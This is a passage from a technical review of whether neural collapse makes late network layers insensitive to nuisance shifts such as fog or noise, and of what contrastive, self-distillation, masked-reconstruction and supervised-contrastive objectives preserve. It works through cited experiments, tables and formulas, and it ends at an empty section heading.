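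In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found that much within-class structure survives neural collapse. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until measurements of NC1 and NC2 confirmed collapse. Within each of the five clusters, the penultimate features formed two smaller clusters that matched the original classes and persisted after 1,000 passes through the data. They labelled these smaller clusters with an unsupervised method and trained a linear probe on the labels. The probe identified the ten original classes in test images with 93 per cent accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. Complete collapse onto five points would have limited the probe to 50 per cent.

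So NC1 can be very low while the remaining variation is still easy to decode, as when a layer shrinks a nuisance signal without removing it. But aeroplanes and dogs differ far more than a dog in clear weather differs from the same dog in fog, and the experiment did not test whether such a faint nuisance remains as easy to decode.

### Collapse without invariance

Collapse and invariance can look alike, since both bring the representations of a dog in sunlight and a dog in shade closer together. Invariance removes one kind of variation regardless of the labels, so a layer that is invariant to brightness may still separate every breed of dog. Collapse removes all variation within a label. If a network trained on the label "dog" collapsed completely, its representations would no longer distinguish dogs by breed, pose or weather.

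A network can reach neural collapse and still be sensitive to nuisance shift, as training on random labels shows most clearly. Galanti and colleagues cite experiments in which networks collapsed despite such labels. Suppose the training set contains the same dog in clear weather and in fog, and the two photographs happen to get different labels. A fully collapsed network has an NC1 of zero, but it must map the photographs to different class means, which are as far apart as those of any two classes, so its response to the fog is as large as possible.

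Like minimality, complete collapse on clear-weather photographs puts no limit on how strongly the features respond to fog.

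## Whether neural collapse makes late layers insensitive

If every picture of a dog had the same penultimate features, a dog in fog could not stand out from a dog in clear weather, and a distance score would miss the fog. The argument has four steps:

1. After long training, the training images of a class have nearly the same penultimate features.
2. New ordinary images of the class land on the same point.
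3. Images of the class with a shifted nuisance, such as fog, land there too.
4. The distance to the training features is therefore equally small for ordinary and foggy images, so it cannot reveal the fog.

Neural collapse is only the first step in explaining why late layers become insensitive to nuisance shift. NC1 is measured on training images, so a low value doesn't establish where the network maps new images, foggy or clear.

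### How much depends on each premise

Suppose a layer has one feature, which measures how far a picture lies from the centre of its class. The values in the table are invented.

| State of the layer | Spread of training images | Spread of new ordinary images | Movement caused by fog | Movement divided by spread of new ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collapse | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Only training images collapse | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
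| New ordinary images collapse too | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| Everything shrinks equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| The effect of fog shrinks most | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The value in the last column determines how well distance separates foggy pictures from new ordinary ones. If only the training images collapse, that value stays the same, but a threshold set on those images would flag most new ordinary pictures. If new ordinary pictures collapse and foggy ones do not, fog becomes ten times easier to detect. Distance fails only in the last row, where the effect of fog shrinks more than the ordinary variation.

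Unshifted test images do not collapse as fully as training images. Hui and colleagues found that the within-class spread of test images levelled off well above zero. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) accordingly treat collapse as mainly a property of optimisation that often fails to appear on test data.

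A measurement on portraits supports the same conclusion. For groups such as blond men, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, divided the average squared distance between training and test images by that among the training images. For rare groups, this ratio differed from 1 most at the penultimate layer. They interpreted this as sensitivity to distribution shift, but the training and test images come from the same group, so the network may have drawn together its representations of the few blond men in the training set without doing the same for new ones.

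There is even less reason to expect foggy pictures to join the cluster if training included only clear weather, because the loss then doesn't depend on where the network maps them. If training did include fog, foggy pictures should behave like other new images.

### Where misclassified images go

Falling accuracy shows that some corrupted images leave their class's cluster, because an image whose final features stayed the same would keep its predicted label. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 70.8 per cent at the mildest severity to 38.8 per cent at the most severe. The same images appear at both severities, so on average at least 32 per cent of them must have crossed a boundary between classes.

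An image whose features cross a decision boundary may land in the empty space between clusters, where a distance score can detect it, or inside another class's cluster. If fog moves a dog image's features exactly onto the cat mean, their distance to the nearest class mean is zero, even though fog has moved them as far as replacing the dog with a cat would.

Chen and colleagues measured where such images go. For an image with features h and a class with weight vector w, they computed

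d = ‖ h/‖h‖ − w/‖w‖ ‖

which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are 60 degrees apart. On ImageNet photographs with severe noise or snow, misclassified images lay much farther from the weight vector of their true class than from that of the class the network chose. As the corruption grew worse, the gap widened.

Most of this is close to the definition of a misclassification. If all weight vectors have the same length and the classifier has no bias terms, it always chooses the class with the smallest d. It is more informative that misclassified images lay farther, on average, from the weight vector of their chosen class than correctly classified images did from theirs. They had moved towards a wrong class without quite reaching its centre, so a distance score may catch some of them. How many it catches depends on how much the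 distances of the two groups overlap, which can't be determined from the difference in averages alone.

Uselis and Oh found signs that the last few layers worsen the damage that corruption does to recognition. They took a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and trained linear probes on its features for severely corrupted images. Averaged over corruptions, a probe on the sixth of eight layers classified 75.3 per cent of new corrupted images correctly, compared with 69.9 per cent for a probe on the penultimate layer. The sixth layer has eight times as many features, but reducing them to the same 512 dimensions still left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely improved accuracy on the penultimate features.

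We would expect this if late layers push ambiguous images towards one cluster or another. At the sixth layer, a noisy image of a dog may lie between the dog and cat clusters but still contain some information that identifies it as a dog. Once later layers have moved it into the cat cluster, even a new classifier trained on noisy images cannot always distinguish it from the cats. The experiment did not vary the degree of collapse, so it cannot establish that collapse is the cause. The benefit of using an earlier layer also depends on the network and the data. With a vision transformer, the best earlier layer gained 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C and lost 0.2 on CIFAR-100-C.

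### Evidence that collapse helps detection

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) report in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* that collapse makes unusual images easier to detect. They trained a VGG17 on 100 ImageNet classes and measured NC1, which is lower when collapse is stronger, at different layers. Across layers and four sets of unusual images, NC1 correlated with detection error at R = 0.77, so detection error tended to be lower in layers with stronger collapse. NC1 correlated at R = −0.60 with the error of probes trained to recognise the classes in those sets, so the more collapsed layers tended to transfer worse.

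The layers also differ in depth, and anything else that changes with depth would produce a similar correlation. Harun and colleagues therefore tried to control collapse directly. They divided each network into an encoder followed by a two-layer projector. They trained the encoder to keep its features spread out and fixed the projector's weights to a simplex to encourage collapse. In the VGG17, NC1 was 2.175 at the encoder and 0.393 at the projector.

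The detector was the energy score, and the error is FPR95, the share of out-of-distribution images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of ordinary images. Seven of the eight test sets represent new classes, such as flowers, birds and aircraft. The eighth, ImageNet-R, comes closest to a nuisance shift, so the table shows it separately from the average of the other seven.

| Network | ImageNet-R, encoder | ImageNet-R, projector | Other seven, encoder | Other seven, projector |
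|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 67.2 | 60.9 | 90.5 | 65.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 88.3 | 70.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 69.7 | 61.7 | 87.3 | 71.8 |
| ViT-Tiny | 83.8 | 81.1 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| ViT-Small | 82.5 | 76.0 | 92.6 | 83.0 |

The projector did better on every set, but by only 3 to 8 percentage points on ImageNet-R, compared with 8 to 25 on the others. Even the smaller advantage may not be due to the change of style, because the networks were trained on 100 classes and ImageNet-R has 200, so at least half of its classes were new to them. The other seven sets are not free of nuisance shift either. The VGG17's largest gain was on CIFAR-100, whose tiny images look blurred when enlarged to the network's input size.

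By the data processing inequality, the projector holds no information about an unusual image that the encoder lacks, but the energy score can make better use of that information at the projector than at the encoder.

NC1 also poorly predicts which version of a network detects best. Replacing VGG17's trainable projector with the fixed one lowered NC1 from 0.498 to 0.393 and average error from 74.0 to 65.1 per cent, as the theory predicts. But a fixed projector with only one layer had an even lower NC1 of 0.375 and an error of 87.4 per cent. Across seven versions of the VGG17 projector for which Harun and colleagues report both figures, the rank correlation between NC1 and error is only about 0.2. With ViT-Tiny, their method improved detection over ordinary training, although the projector was slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network.

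Two other lines of work use collapse for detection. Haas, Yolland and Rabus reported in 2022 that scaling features to unit length makes collapse happen earlier in training and improves detection. In the VGG17, the same scaling reduced both NC1 and the error. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) describes a detector that Liu and Qin built on the geometry of collapse. It scores an image by how close its features lie to the classifier's weight vectors and by the length of its feature vector. The method relies on ordinary images lying near the weight vector of their class and unusual ones lying farther away. A corrupted image of a dog whose features end up near the weight vector for cats would therefore be scored as ordinary, unless its feature vector were unusually short.

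### Evidence that collapse hides changes

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite case, arguing that collapse concentrates feature variance in the few directions that separate the classes. A change in the structure of an image, such as sensor noise, moves the features mainly in the remaining directions. According to the paper, a nearest-neighbour distance does not detect this movement because it is tiny compared with the feature vector.

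The length of the feature vector does not matter here, because a nearest-neighbour distance depends only on differences between vectors. However, ordinary variation can hide the noise. Suppose a new ordinary image typically lies 0.3 from its nearest training neighbours, almost entirely along the class directions, and ordinary images vary by only 0.01 in the remaining directions. If noise moves an image by 0.1 in the remaining directions, its distance grows from 0.3 to √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.316, an increase of about 5 per cent. Measured in the remaining directions alone, the same movement is ten times the ordinary variation.

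So the blind spot exists only because ordinary images still vary along the class directions. If new images collapsed completely, their distance to the training features would be zero and a movement of 0.1 would be obvious. Peng and colleagues' own theorem relies on this. It assumes that the average scores of ordinary and unusual images stay at least Δ apart while the spread σ of the ordinary scores shrinks, and it bounds the error by 4σ²/Δ², which goes to zero. Complete collapse of ordinary images therefore makes detection perfect as long as unusual images stay away from the cluster. The theorem assumes that they do, and so that step 3 of the argument is false.

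Their remedy splits the features into the main directions and the rest, computes a nearest-neighbour distance in each part, and divides each distance by its usual spread before averaging the two. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on handwritten digits, this cut FPR95 from 31.3 to 2.3 per cent. However, the energy score, computed from the same network's class scores, already reached 0.01 per cent, so the digits were hard to detect only with some scores. With a different network, DenseNet-101, the plain nearest-neighbour distance reached 1.6 per cent on digits, compared with 5.5 for the remedy. Digits are also a new kind of object, so neither result isolates the effect of a nuisance shift.

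Ray tested the effect of collapse by adding a penalty called CenterLoss, which pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty made the classes more compact and slightly raised accuracy. But it lowered the average AUROC for detecting house numbers, new CIFAR-100 classes and pure noise from 94.83 to 93.66 per cent.

This comparison used one random starting point for each version. When Ray trained the version with the penalty from five starting points, its AUROC ranged from 92.09 to 94.48 per cent, a spread about twice the difference that Ray attributes to CenterLoss. The single run without the penalty beat all five, but this only suggests that the penalty lowers AUROC. A small network, trained on examples of house numbers and noise, produced the score by combining the Mahalanobis distance with two other measures, so the AUROC does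 not reflect that distance alone. Ray suggests that tight clusters make the covariance matrix hard to invert reliably, but did not test this.

Probabilistic skip connections, a method from January 2025, address the same concern without changing the training. They use measures of collapse to choose an intermediate layer of a trained network, then fit a probability model to that layer's features. This guards against the final layers losing distance information, whatever the cause.

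### What happens to corrupted images

The most direct test of step 3 uses images whose class has not changed. Peng and colleagues ran several detectors on seven kinds of corruption from CIFAR-100-C. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for four of the corruptions and the average over all seven. NeCo, another detector built on neural collapse, measures the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the main directions of the training features.

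| Detector | Gaussian noise | Low contrast | Frost | Zoom blur | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.7 | 70.7 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 74.0 |
| NeCo | 79.3 | 71.5 | 72.7 | 71.5 | 75.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.1 | 84.1 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.4 | 84.9 | 82.6 | 76.6 | 86.4 |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 94.9 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 77.6 | 87.7 |

The abstract reports an improvement on Gaussian noise from 79.7 to 94.9 per cent, but the lower figure is for softmax confidence. Plain nearest-neighbour distance had already reached 93.4 per cent. Penultimate features therefore remain quite sensitive to noise, and most corrupted images were still distinguishable from ordinary ones. Blur is harder to detect, perhaps because it removes detail instead of adding an unfamiliar pattern and so leaves the image closer to ordinary ones, though the experiment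 did not examine why.

Uselis and Oh measured neural collapse on corrupted images using the same ratio as Zhou and colleagues, within-class variance divided by the squared distance between class means. In a ResNet-18, this proxy for NC1 was lowest at the penultimate layer on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, as it is on clean images.

That doesn't establish step 3, because the class means in this calculation come from the corrupted images themselves. If noise moved all the dog images to one new point, far from any clean image, the measure would be just as low. A low value means that corrupted dog images cluster tightly relative to the gaps between classes, but not necessarily near the clean ones.

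The same network's penultimate layer also had a higher sensitivity score under corruption than its intermediate layers. This counts against the idea that late layers are blind, but the score needs care. Let V₁ be the total variance of the ordinary features, V₂ that of the corrupted features, and δ the distance between their means. The average squared distance is V₁ + V₂ + δ² between the two groups and 2V₁ within the ordinary one, so the score works out as

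|V₂ − V₁ + δ²| / (2V₁)

If corruption leaves the mean unchanged and halves the variance, the score is 0.25, even though the corrupted images lie closer to the centre than ordinary ones. A high score shows that the layer responds to the corruption, but a detector that flags large distances might still miss it.

Uselis and Oh also compared each feature's distribution on clean and corrupted images, using 40-bin histograms. The two distributions generally differed more at the last layer than at intermediate layers. The penultimate features therefore still carry some information about the corruption, regardless of how distance changes.

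### Why the results disagree

The experiments that favour collapse mostly test the detection of new classes. Collapse gathers the known classes into tight clusters with empty space between them, and an image of an unknown animal, which shares some features with several classes, may fall into that space. An image of a dog in fog still belongs to a known class. Late layers tend to move it towards the dog cluster if the network recognises it, and may move it towards the cat cluster if the network does not. Either movement reduces its distance to the nearest cluster. Collapse could therefore help detect new classes but hinder the detection of nuisance shift, which would fit the projector's smaller advantage on ImageNet-R.

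The choice of score also matters. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many detectors on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained in several ways. Detectors tended to rank similarly on networks that were similar on eight measures of collapse, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Scores that compare an image with class prototypes or decision boundaries did better when the features were more collapsed and better aligned with the classifier's weights. Scores based on gradients or on the overall shape of the feature distribution did better when collapse was weaker.

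The link was strong enough for a simple model trained on VGG-13 networks to shortlist detectors for ResNet-18 networks using only the measures of collapse. Compared with always using the best single detector, the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55 to 80 per cent. Whether collapse helps detection may therefore depend on the score used, even on the same kind of network.

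Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that rebuilding the features from only their main directions broadly improved detectors on convolutional networks. Peng and colleagues instead amplify the directions that this procedure discards. The two methods are compatible if new classes appear mainly in the directions that separate known classes and noise appears mainly in other directions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grouped their test sets by semantic distance from the training data, so their results provide little evidence about nuisance shift, such as fog in a photo of a dog.

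Finally, layers differ in ways that NC1 does not capture. Harun and colleagues compared an ordinary VGG17 with the encoder and projector of a network trained to resist collapse in its encoder. The VGG17's NC1 of 0.766 lay between those of the encoder and the projector, but its detection error was 94.9 per cent, higher than the encoder's 87.6 and the projector's 65.1. A layer's value as a detector evidently depends on how the network was trained as well as on how tightly its classes cluster.

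### What this explanation predicts

Where collapse does hide a nuisance, it should do so by shrinking the distances that the nuisance creates between features. This shrinkage should appear abruptly in the last layers, where collapse is strongest, and keep growing after the training error has reached zero. Accumulated invariance predicts that the distances shrink earlier and more gradually.

The prediction about depth is the weaker of the two, because partial collapse can extend to much earlier layers. In a network that follows He and Su's law, any resulting loss of distance would also be gradual across layers. Zhou and colleagues found a sharper late increase in collapse on ImageNet, so a late drop in distance should be easier to recognise there.

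The prediction about time separates the explanations better. To test it, one could save copies of a network when it first classifies every training image correctly and at intervals afterwards. For each copy, one would measure how well distance separates corrupted test images from clean ones, and train a probe on the same features to detect the corruption. If collapse is responsible, the separation by distance should get worse from copy to copy as NC1 falls, even if test accuracy hardly changes. If the probe keeps working, the corruption is still decodable. If the separation by distance stops changing or improves once the training error reaches zero, collapse does not make the layer insensitive.

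## What self-supervised and contrastive objectives keep

A network trained on labels has the same target for every picture of a dog, so its loss does not reward it for telling one dog picture from another. Self-supervised training takes its target from the pictures themselves. In the contrastive version, the network has to match an altered copy of a picture to the same picture among altered copies of many others. Background, lighting and other details that the label doesn't specify can help with this, so training encourages the network to keep them. But the network also has to ignore whatever the alterations change, which can remove information that a network trained on labels would have kept.

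### One step of contrastive training

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Alter each picture twice at random, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. This gives two views of the picture.
2. Pass each view through the encoder, which is the network one wants to train, and then through the projector, a small extra network whose output vector has length one.
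3. Take the output q for one view. Compare it with k⁺, the output for the other view of the same picture (the positive), and with each k⁻, the output for a view of some other picture (a negative).
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the InfoNCE loss:

L = −ln [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / (exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ)) ]

The product q·k is the cosine of the angle between two outputs, and the temperature τ sets how much small differences in angle matter. The fraction is the probability p⁺ of picking the right view, so this is ordinary cross-entropy with every picture as its own class. Ignoring the constraint on length, gradient descent moves q in the direction

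(1 − p⁺)·k⁺ − Σ p⁻·k⁻

where p⁻ is the probability that each negative receives. The first term pulls the two views of a picture together. The second pushes other pictures away, and it pushes hardest on those that are already close.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) explain in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* that the loss L also gives a lower bound on the information shared by the two views, I(v₁; v₂) ≥ ln K − L, where K is the number of candidates. A low loss therefore proves that the views share a lot of information, though with 4,096 candidates it can prove at most 12 bits.

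### Why detail lowers the loss

Four pictures show a dog on snow, a dog on grass, a cat on snow and a cat on grass. One network represents only the animal and puts dogs at (1, 0) and cats at (−1, 0). A second network represents both the animal and the background and puts the four pictures at the corners of a square, (±0.71, ±0.71). The table gives the InfoNCE loss with τ = 0.5, one positive and three negatives. In the last column, the alteration replaces the background of every view with snow or grass at random.

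| What the output represents | Both views keep the background | Each view gets a random background |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Animal and background | 0.25 | 1.10 |

In the middle column, representing the background cuts the loss by almost two thirds. Without it, the two dogs always get the same score, and the loss is at least ln 2 = 0.69 at any temperature. In a realistic batch of 4,096 pictures in ten equal classes, about 410 share each class, so an output that represents only the class has a loss of at least ln 410 ≈ 6.0, or 8.7 bits. Representing the information that distinguishes pictures within a class would not lower a classifier's loss.

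In the last column the background matches only by chance, so representing it raises the loss. Colour jitter likewise penalises features that respond to colour, and random blur penalises features that respond to sharpness. This pressure is more direct than in a classifier, which can keep brightness in a direction that its scores ignore. InfoNCE compares the projector's outputs themselves, so any difference between the outputs for two views raises the loss. A very small difference raises it very little, so a trace of the colour may remain.

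### The content and style theorem

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turn this into a theorem. They call the variables that the alterations never change content, and those that may change style. Let g(x) be the network's output for a picture x, and x̃ an altered version of x. Training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

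where E is the average over pairs and H is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over their range. InfoNCE approaches an objective of this kind as the number of negatives grows. The theorem states that g(x) is then an invertible function of the content alone, so it keeps all the content and no style beyond what the content already reveals. It needs these assumptions:

- A smooth, invertible function produces the picture from the content and style variables.
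- The variables are continuous, and practically every combination of them can occur.
- Each style variable has some chance of changing, and can then take any value near its old one.
- The network is smooth, has exactly as many outputs as there are content variables, and reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited data.

The proof first constructs an output that depends only on content and is evenly spread. This output achieves both the lowest possible distance between views and the highest possible entropy, so any other optimal solution must do the same. Such a solution can't depend on style, because its output would then differ between views, and it can't merge different contents, because its output would then not be evenly spread.

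Whether a feature is content or style in this sense depends on the augmentations and has little to do with its meaning. A camera's noise pattern is content if no augmentation changes it, and a bird's colour is style under colour jitter even if it identifies the species.

Style that depends on content can also be recovered from the representation. In simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues recovered content with an R² of 0.98 or more. For style, R² was 0.07 when the variables were independent and every style variable changed, but 0.80 when style depended on content. If the network has more outputs than there are content variables, it encodes some of the style in the extra ones, because that raises the entropy.

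They then tested real alterations on rendered images of seven kinds of object under a coloured spotlight. The table shows how well they could predict four properties from the eight outputs the loss was applied to. Class is scored by accuracy, where guessing gives 0.14, and the other three properties by R².

| Alterations | Class | Background hue | Object position | Spotlight position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
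| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Colour distortion removed the hue, as predicted. With small crops, the class readout was no better than guessing, although the class should have survived because cropping doesn't change it. Apparently the network could match the views by background hue alone and learned little else. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) describes the same shortcut, in which low-level image statistics alone can satisfy the objective when alterations are weak.

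The last row is harder to reconcile with the claim by von Kügelgen and colleagues that the two alterations together isolate the class. Cropping should have made position useless, but the spotlight's position was still almost fully readable, perhaps because the shading on the object reveals it in any crop.

The theorem also doesn't determine how far apart the outputs for different pictures lie, since an invertible function can rearrange them. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) gives an extreme case. If no altered version of one picture matches an altered version of another, swapping the pictures' outputs leaves the loss unchanged. The outputs for two photographs of a dog, one in fog and one in clear weather, could then be close together or far apart at the same loss, depending on the architecture and the optimiser.

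### Choosing what the views share

Tian and colleagues argue that the best views share all the information the later task needs and nothing more. They trained networks on pairs of patches from the same photograph and moved the patches further apart to reduce the information they share. As the offset grew, accuracy on two sets of small photographs rose and then fell, peaking at 128 pixels. However, a detector of nuisance shift may need the detail that is irrelevant to recognition, so the best views for recognition may not be the best for detection.

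Xiao and colleagues measured how much information an encoder's features lose because of one alteration. They trained ResNet-50 encoders on 100 ImageNet classes with MoCo, a contrastive method. They then used a linear readout of the features to predict which of four rotations a picture had, a task where chance accuracy is 25 per cent.

| Training | Rotation, per cent | Object class, per cent |
|---|---|---|
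| Labels | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| MoCo | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo, each view rotated separately | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| MoCo, both views rotated by the same angle | 45.5 | 78.1 |
| Xiao and colleagues' method, with rotation | 65.2 | 80.2 |

Rotating the views separately made the angle much harder to read, but not impossible. The angle was easiest to read from the network trained on labels, so contrastive training does not always keep more information than supervised training, even about a property that its augmentations don't change.

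The fourth row conflicts with a simple reading of the theorem, which says that the angle counts as content and should survive when both views share it. The angle was barely easier to read than before, probably because it supplies at most 2 bits and the network can tell most pictures apart without it.

Their own method trains the network to keep the angle. For each alteration, it adds a separate projector and an extra view with the same setting for that alteration as the first view. At the rotation projector, the view with the same angle is the positive, and views of the same picture at other angles are negatives. The shared encoder has to represent the angle to reduce this loss. When both colour and rotation were treated this way, the method reached 44.0 per cent accuracy on photographs of 1,010 species, compared with 36.2 per cent for MoCo with ordinary colour jitter. *Leave-One-EquiVariant*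 (2024) uses similar projectors for music.

### Easy detail can crowd out the rest

Once a network can tell its pictures apart, learning further detail lowers the loss very little. If every picture carried its own 12-bit serial number, the network could match views among 4,096 pictures without using the animals in them. Failing to learn useful features because others suffice is called feature suppression. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* that it happens in a linear model. If the output has too few dimensions for all the features, the solution with the smallest weights represents those that vary most, and the class is lost if it isn't among them. More dimensions don't help if there are enough irrelevant features to identify every picture and the alterations disturb the class more than they disturb those features.

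Xue and colleagues tested this by adding a channel of random bits to images of handwritten digits, with the same bits in every view of an image. The digits became harder to decode with more bits and easier to decode with a larger output. On CIFAR-100 with a single random bit, accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 11.7 to 38.5 per cent as they widened the network. That comparison is less clean because a wider network has more capacity overall.

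If one scanner produced every training image, information about the scanner does not help tell the images apart. Contrastive training therefore does not directly reward the network for representing that information, and colour jitter may even make the network less responsive to a new scanner's tint.

### Four families of objectives

Contrastive learning is one of several ways to train without class labels. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) also lists masked modelling, denoising and joint embedding. The table compares the four families that matter most for image features.

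| Family | Task | What the objective rewards | What it discards or ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised contrastive (SimCLR, MoCo) | Find the other view of a picture among views of other pictures | Whatever the views share and other pictures lack | Whatever the alterations change |
| Self-distillation (BYOL, DINO) | Match the output of a slowly updated copy of the network for another view | Whatever the views share | Whatever the alterations change |
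| Masked reconstruction | Fill in the hidden parts of a picture | Whatever helps to predict the hidden parts, including colour and lighting | Detail that the visible parts cannot predict |
| Image-text contrastive (CLIP) | Find the caption that belongs to a picture | Whatever captions reveal | Whatever captions leave out |

Self-distillation has no negatives, so its loss doesn't explicitly reward telling pictures apart. *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering* (2026) describes BYOL as simply maximising invariance across views. A constant output would be perfectly invariant, and these methods avoid it with techniques such as updating the copy slowly and, in DINO, balancing its outputs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues left open whether such techniques also maximise entropy. If they don't, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network keeps all the content.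 DINOv2 also trains the network to predict the copy's features for hidden patches, which should favour more local detail.

To fill in a hidden patch of a dark, yellowish photograph, a network trained with masked reconstruction has to represent that the photograph is dark and yellowish. The objective does not require the same output for two views. Independent sensor noise matters only indirectly. Under squared error, the best prediction for a hidden pixel is its expected value, which zero-mean noise in that pixel does not change, but the noise level affects how much the network should rely on the visible pixels.

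CLIP uses an InfoNCE-type loss, but the second "view" of each image is its caption. If captions mention fog, representing fog helps reduce the loss. If all the dog pictures in a batch have the caption "a photo of a dog", the network cannot reduce the loss by distinguishing them. Few captions mention compression or sensor noise, so representing either does little directly to reduce the loss. However, the loss doesn't penalise representing them, as it would if augmentations made them differ between two views of the same image.

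### Positives that share a class

*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) keeps the contrastive form but counts every picture of the same class as a positive. In the four-picture example, the dog on grass becomes a second positive for the dog on snow. An output that represents only the animal still has a loss of 0.71, averaged over both positives. Adding the background to the output now raises the loss to 1.25, even if the views leave the background unchanged.

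Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, prove that the supervised contrastive loss is lowest exactly when the features of each class collapse to a single point and these points form a regular simplex, as in neural collapse. They prove the same for cross-entropy if the length of the features is limited. Both results assume equally large classes, enough dimensions for the simplex and an encoder that can map any image to any point, and they leave out the projector. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR images, the features of training images clustered more tightly around their class means with the supervised contrastive loss than with cross-entropy.

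Like neural collapse, this result concerns training images. Xue and colleagues prove that some solutions with the lowest loss separate subclasses in new images, but the solution with the smallest weights does not. They also trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 and tested how well a linear readout could identify the 100 finer classes. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the broad classes did not fall. The network had learned the finer distinctions and later lost them, at least in a linearly readable form.

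Adding the ordinary contrastive loss counteracts this. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, a weighted sum of the two losses raised accuracy on the finer classes from 26.1 to 41.4 per cent. The combined loss also reduced feature suppression, because the supervised part still trains the network to represent the class.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, add a loss term that pushes apart pictures of the same class while keeping the views of each picture together. They prove that, for two classes and a range of weights on this term, splitting each class into two points gives a lower loss than collapsing it to one point or spreading it evenly over the sphere. But pictures of one class can swap places without changing the loss, so a fluffy dog might lie among the smooth-haired ones. They therefore append features from an autoencoder trained to reconstruct each picture. The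 combination improved transfer from broad to finer classes by an average of 11.1 percentage points across five datasets.

### The projector

Practitioners usually discard the projector after contrastive training and use the encoder's features. Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, used several self-supervised methods to train ResNet-50 encoders with a three-layer projector, then put linear probes on each layer. Probes on the encoder's output classified ImageNet images up to about 30 percentage points more accurately than probes on the projector's output. The loss is computed on the projector's output, so only that output has to be invariant, and earlier layers can still respond to colour or position. In rendered scenes, the object's rotation, the floor's hue and the lighting were also easiest to predict from features before the projector.

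The encoder's advantage over the projector depends on the task, because the last layers become suited to the training loss, whether or not it uses labels. When Bordes and colleagues used the same contrastive loss but chose positives by class, the projector's output became better than the encoder's for ImageNet classification.

Recent theory tries to explain why the encoder keeps more. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, write Z₁ for the encoder's features, Z₂ for the projector's output, R for the contrastive target and Y for the label of a later task. They prove that

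I(Y; Z₁) ≥ I(Z₁; R) − I(Z₁; Z₂) + I(R; Y)

and conclude that a good projector should pass on little beyond what the target needs. But in their model I(Z₁; R) cannot exceed I(Z₁; Z₂), so the right-hand side never exceeds I(R; Y), which the data processing inequality guarantees anyway. Their upper bound is more informative. It shows that the encoder can hold more information about the label than the projector does only to the extent that the projector discards some of Z₁. In their experiments, estimates of both bounds did track accuracy across different projectors.

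Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, explains geometrically how a projector can discard changes that remain in the encoder. If J is the matrix of the projector's derivatives, a small change v in the encoder's features changes the projector's output by Jv. A perfectly invariant projector has Jv = 0 for every direction v in which an alteration moves the features, so its output stays the same even though the features change. The proof assumes that the encoder still responds to the alteration, which is the part that most needs explaining.

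Chaudhry also measured the effect in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Rotating a picture produced about 22 times less squared spread at the projector's output than in the encoder's features, mostly because of a change of scale. Distances between rotated copies shrank 4.76-fold and distances between classes shrank 3.89-fold, so the effect of rotation relative to the distances between classes shrank only about 1.2-fold. Accuracy on the object classes fell from 52.3 per cent at the encoder to 37.6 per cent at the projector with a linear probe, and from 55.5 to 43.6 per cent with a nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe had a larger advantage at the projector, which suggests that some of the information the linear probe missed there was still present but harder to decode.

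### Cutting layers from a supervised network

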